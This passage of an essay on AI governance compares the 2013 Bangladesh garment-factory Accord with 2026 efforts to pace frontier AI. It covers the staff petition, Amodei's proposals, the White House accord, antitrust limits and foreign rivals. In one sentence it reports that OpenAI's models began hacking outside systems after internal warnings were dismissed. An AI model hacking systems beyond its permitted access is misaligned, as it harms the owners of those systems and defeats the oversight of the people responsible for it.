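If a union thought a brand had broken the Accord, it could take the dispute to the committee and then to binding arbitration, and have a court in the brand's home country enforce the award. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) supported the idea but criticized the arbitration clause as badly drafted.

In 2016, the two global federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought arbitration cases under the Accord against two brands, whose names remain secret. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that the first case to settle was about whether the brand had made suppliers finish repairs on time and helped them afford the work. In the other settlement, IndustriALL reports, a brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund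 for workers. The tribunal ended both cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). The threat of arbitration produced money for repairs, but the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord, so other brands had no public ruling to learn from.

Factories repaired most hazards, but slowly. The Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017) reported that, after four years, factories had repaired 77 per cent of the hazards inspectors first found. By January 2020 they had repaired 91 per cent, but only 273 factories had finished their initial repairs and 1,101 were behind schedule, according to Alchempro's *Bangla Accord units complete only 2% remediation in 1 yr* (2020). Brands had stopped doing business with 167 factories.

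The RMG Sustainability Council (2026), which now runs the inspections, counts 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories, or about 88 each, and has verified repairs to 81 per cent of the hazards. Factories say they have fixed another 7 per cent. The list of factories has changed since 2020, so the fall in the verified share since then does not mean factories have let repairs lapse.

These figures measure repairs rather than lives saved. The absence of another garment-factory disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza is weak evidence that the programme saved lives, because Bangladesh had none on that scale before 2013 either. Inspectors could also miss dangers that the rules left out. In July 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at Multifabs, a factory in the programme. The programme did not inspect boilers at the time, but it does now.

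A rival programme complicates the case for binding rules. Walmart and Gap stayed out of the Accord and helped found the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, where unions did not have an equal say. When the Alliance closed in 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs. But many factories supplied members of both programmes, and the retailers might have done less without the Accord as a standard for comparison.

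The effects on pay and jobs were mixed. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) found in *The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* that conditions in the garment industry improved after the disaster. Women's wages rose at first but later fell, and workers became less likely to have a formal contract. According to their column on the economics site VoxEU, they used six national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in a mix of industries that had followed similar trends. Factories may have recovered some of the cost of repairs from their workers. However, the government also raised the minimum wage in this period, and the study measures the combined effect of all the reforms.

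### Why the Accord lasted

The brands signed the agreement quickly after the disaster because investigators and campaigners had found their labels in the rubble, and each had a reputation to repair. The disaster does not explain why they kept renewing it with the unions, in 2018, 2021 and 2023. By September 2026 the International Accord had 300 signatories and a second programme, in Pakistan. By then each brand was paying a modest, predictable sum, knew that its rivals were paying too, and could face arbitration if it stopped.

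Factory owners were less happy, because they had to make the repairs. They and the government pushed for the foreign-run programme to leave, and in 2020 the new council took over, with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions.

AI developers would find such an agreement harder to accept because they resemble the factories more than the brands. The brands imposed most of the disruption on the factories, whereas a developer would have to delay its own models. The nearest equivalent to the brands might be large customers, such as banks and governments, or the chip and cloud companies on which several developers depend. If these companies refused to deal with any developer that failed an inspection, no developer could gain by failing one. But some of them are unlikely to enforce the agreement neutrally. Google, for example, sells cloud computing, develops its own models and owns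 part of Anthropic.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

Staff at AI developers have mostly tried the third way, pressing for public rules. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed Pacing the Frontier, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. One such tool might let an outsider check how much computing power a company is using for that research. The count was still rising in the first days, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher figure a day after publication.

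The statement asks for the ability to slow down later and, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, does not ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz defends this modest aim in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, arguing that without groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate in an emergency or do so by much worse means.

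OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, while Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take the first of these steps alone.

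President Trump rejected calls for regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia instead signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". The table compares it with the agreement in Bangladesh.

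| | Bangladesh Accord (2013) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 40 brands and 10 unions | Six companies |
| Who checks | An inspector independent of companies and unions | The companies themselves, outside evaluators and company boards |
| Workers' part | Equal votes with companies, safety committees, a right to refuse | No union signed |
| If a company breaks it | Arbitration that courts will enforce | No legal penalty |

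Kanchwala (2026) also notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the White House accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu adds that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Bangladesh Accord, a worker could have taken such a warning to an independent inspector.

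Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators may learn far more than an inspector who visits once a year, but Anthropic gave them access voluntarily, and no contract with its staff or its rivals requires it. The essay also proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. So far, neither the staff's statement nor the executives' plans have obliged any company to slow down.

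### When managers sign the petition

Pacing the Frontier is a doubtful example of employee voice because it asks the government, not the signatories' employers, to act. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. An engineer puts no pressure on her chief executive by signing a statement he has also signed.

She may still feel she is taking a risk. A copy of the Pacing the Frontier list from 28 July shows that 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by then, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names. People seldom do that when they are sure nobody will hold their signature against them, though some may have wanted privacy, and not every company had endorsed the statement.

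The statement can be sincere even with executives' support, since managers under competitive pressure also gain from a rule that binds their rivals. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at a smaller developer, Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Each company can now see that senior people at the others would consider slowing down, which makes it less risky to propose an agreement.

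The drawback is that managers can influence which rules the petitioners ask for. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A company that is ahead has an obvious interest in limits that apply to everyone.

Staff could test how far their managers' support goes by also making demands of their own employers. They might ask each company to let any employee speak to its outside evaluators, or to finish the tests its policy requires before every release. If executives sign a request to Washington but refuse these smaller commitments, staff will see the limits of that support. Schulman has already suggested that companies start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

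### The antitrust limits

Rival companies that agree to delay their products may break the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Unions needed an exemption from antitrust law because a union is partly an agreement among workers not to undercut each other's wages. Congress created the exemption in 1914 and strengthened it in 1932. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union keeps the exemption as long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups".

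An electricians' union in New York City persuaded local contractors to buy equipment only from manufacturers that employed its members, and persuaded those manufacturers to sell in the city only to contractors that also employed them. Wages and profits rose, customers paid more, and manufacturers elsewhere lost the New York market. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law allowed the union to pursue its aims alone, but not to help businesses shut out their competitors.

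*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) concerned the industry-wide coal contract. A small mining company alleged that the union and the large operators had agreed to impose high wages on every mine, knowing that small ones could not pay them. The court held that a union may decide on its own to seek the same terms from every employer, but loses its exemption from antitrust law if it promises one group of employers that it will impose those terms on others.

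On the same day, in *Jewel Tea*, the court upheld a contract that stopped Chicago food shops from selling meat before 9 a.m. or after 6 p.m. The rule restricted when customers could buy meat, but it was closely tied to the butchers' working hours.

Under these cases, a union that negotiated limits on pre-launch overtime with several AI developers would have a good chance of keeping the exemption, even if the limits delayed launches. It would have a much weaker case for a clause that fixed release dates. If OpenAI's managers accepted a testing rule on condition that the union impose it on Meta, both the union and OpenAI could face antitrust liability.

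*Pennington* also protects people who lobby together, including companies and unions that jointly ask the government for a law, even one they hope will hurt a competitor. Executives can therefore safely sign a petition such as Pacing the Frontier, but staff should keep executives out of any cross-company pact about what the companies themselves will do.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 tests when public support for a slowdown becomes an agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They rely largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly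 agreed with it. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

No court has yet ruled on the claim, which looks weak on these facts because executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything. An actual agreement on speed would be much harder to defend, even if it made the public safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule against competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that pressure to offer low prices would lead to dangerous work, but the court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the argument that competition itself is unreasonable.

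Companies have more freedom to share incident reports or agree on how to test a model than to agree on a speed limit, because each can still release its products when it likes. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman has said that safety work can proceed without one. Both could be right, since a joint testing standard probably needs no waiver but a joint speed limit probably does. A law that set the limit would avoid the problem because the companies wouldn't have to make an agreement with each other.

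### Rivals outside the agreement

None of this would bind a developer in China, where the only legal unions belong to a federation that the Communist Party controls. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. Technology workers there still protested in 2019, when they used GitHub, an American site for sharing code, to campaign against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Several Chinese companies' web browsers blocked the page, but in 2021 China's highest court declared such schedules illegal. However, the campaigners were asking the authorities to enforce an existing labour law, and the authorities would probably be less receptive to a demand to slow down a technology that the state wants.

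An outsider matters less the further behind it is. Suppose the companies in an agreement are eight months ahead of a foreign rival and cut their speed by half. They then lose half a month of their lead every month, so the rival catches up after 16 months. That is enough time for a good deal of safety research, but the companies would have to speed up or bring the rival into the agreement before their lead ran out. If the rival depends on copying their models, it will slow down too and the lead will last longer.

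The Bangladesh Accord shows one way to put pressure on a company whose workers have little power. Bangladeshi unions were weak, but the factories needed foreign customers, and unions abroad helped bind those customers to the accord. Governments can apply similar pressure through access to their markets. The EU AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that sells a model in the European Union, wherever its staff work.

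Governments cannot use access to their markets to restrict a model that a foreign developer uses only in its own country, including one that automates the developer's own research. Limits on such models would require an agreement between governments and a way to verify that both sides comply. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. The two governments can use a hotline to warn each other after something has gone wrong, but not to confirm that the other side has slowed down.
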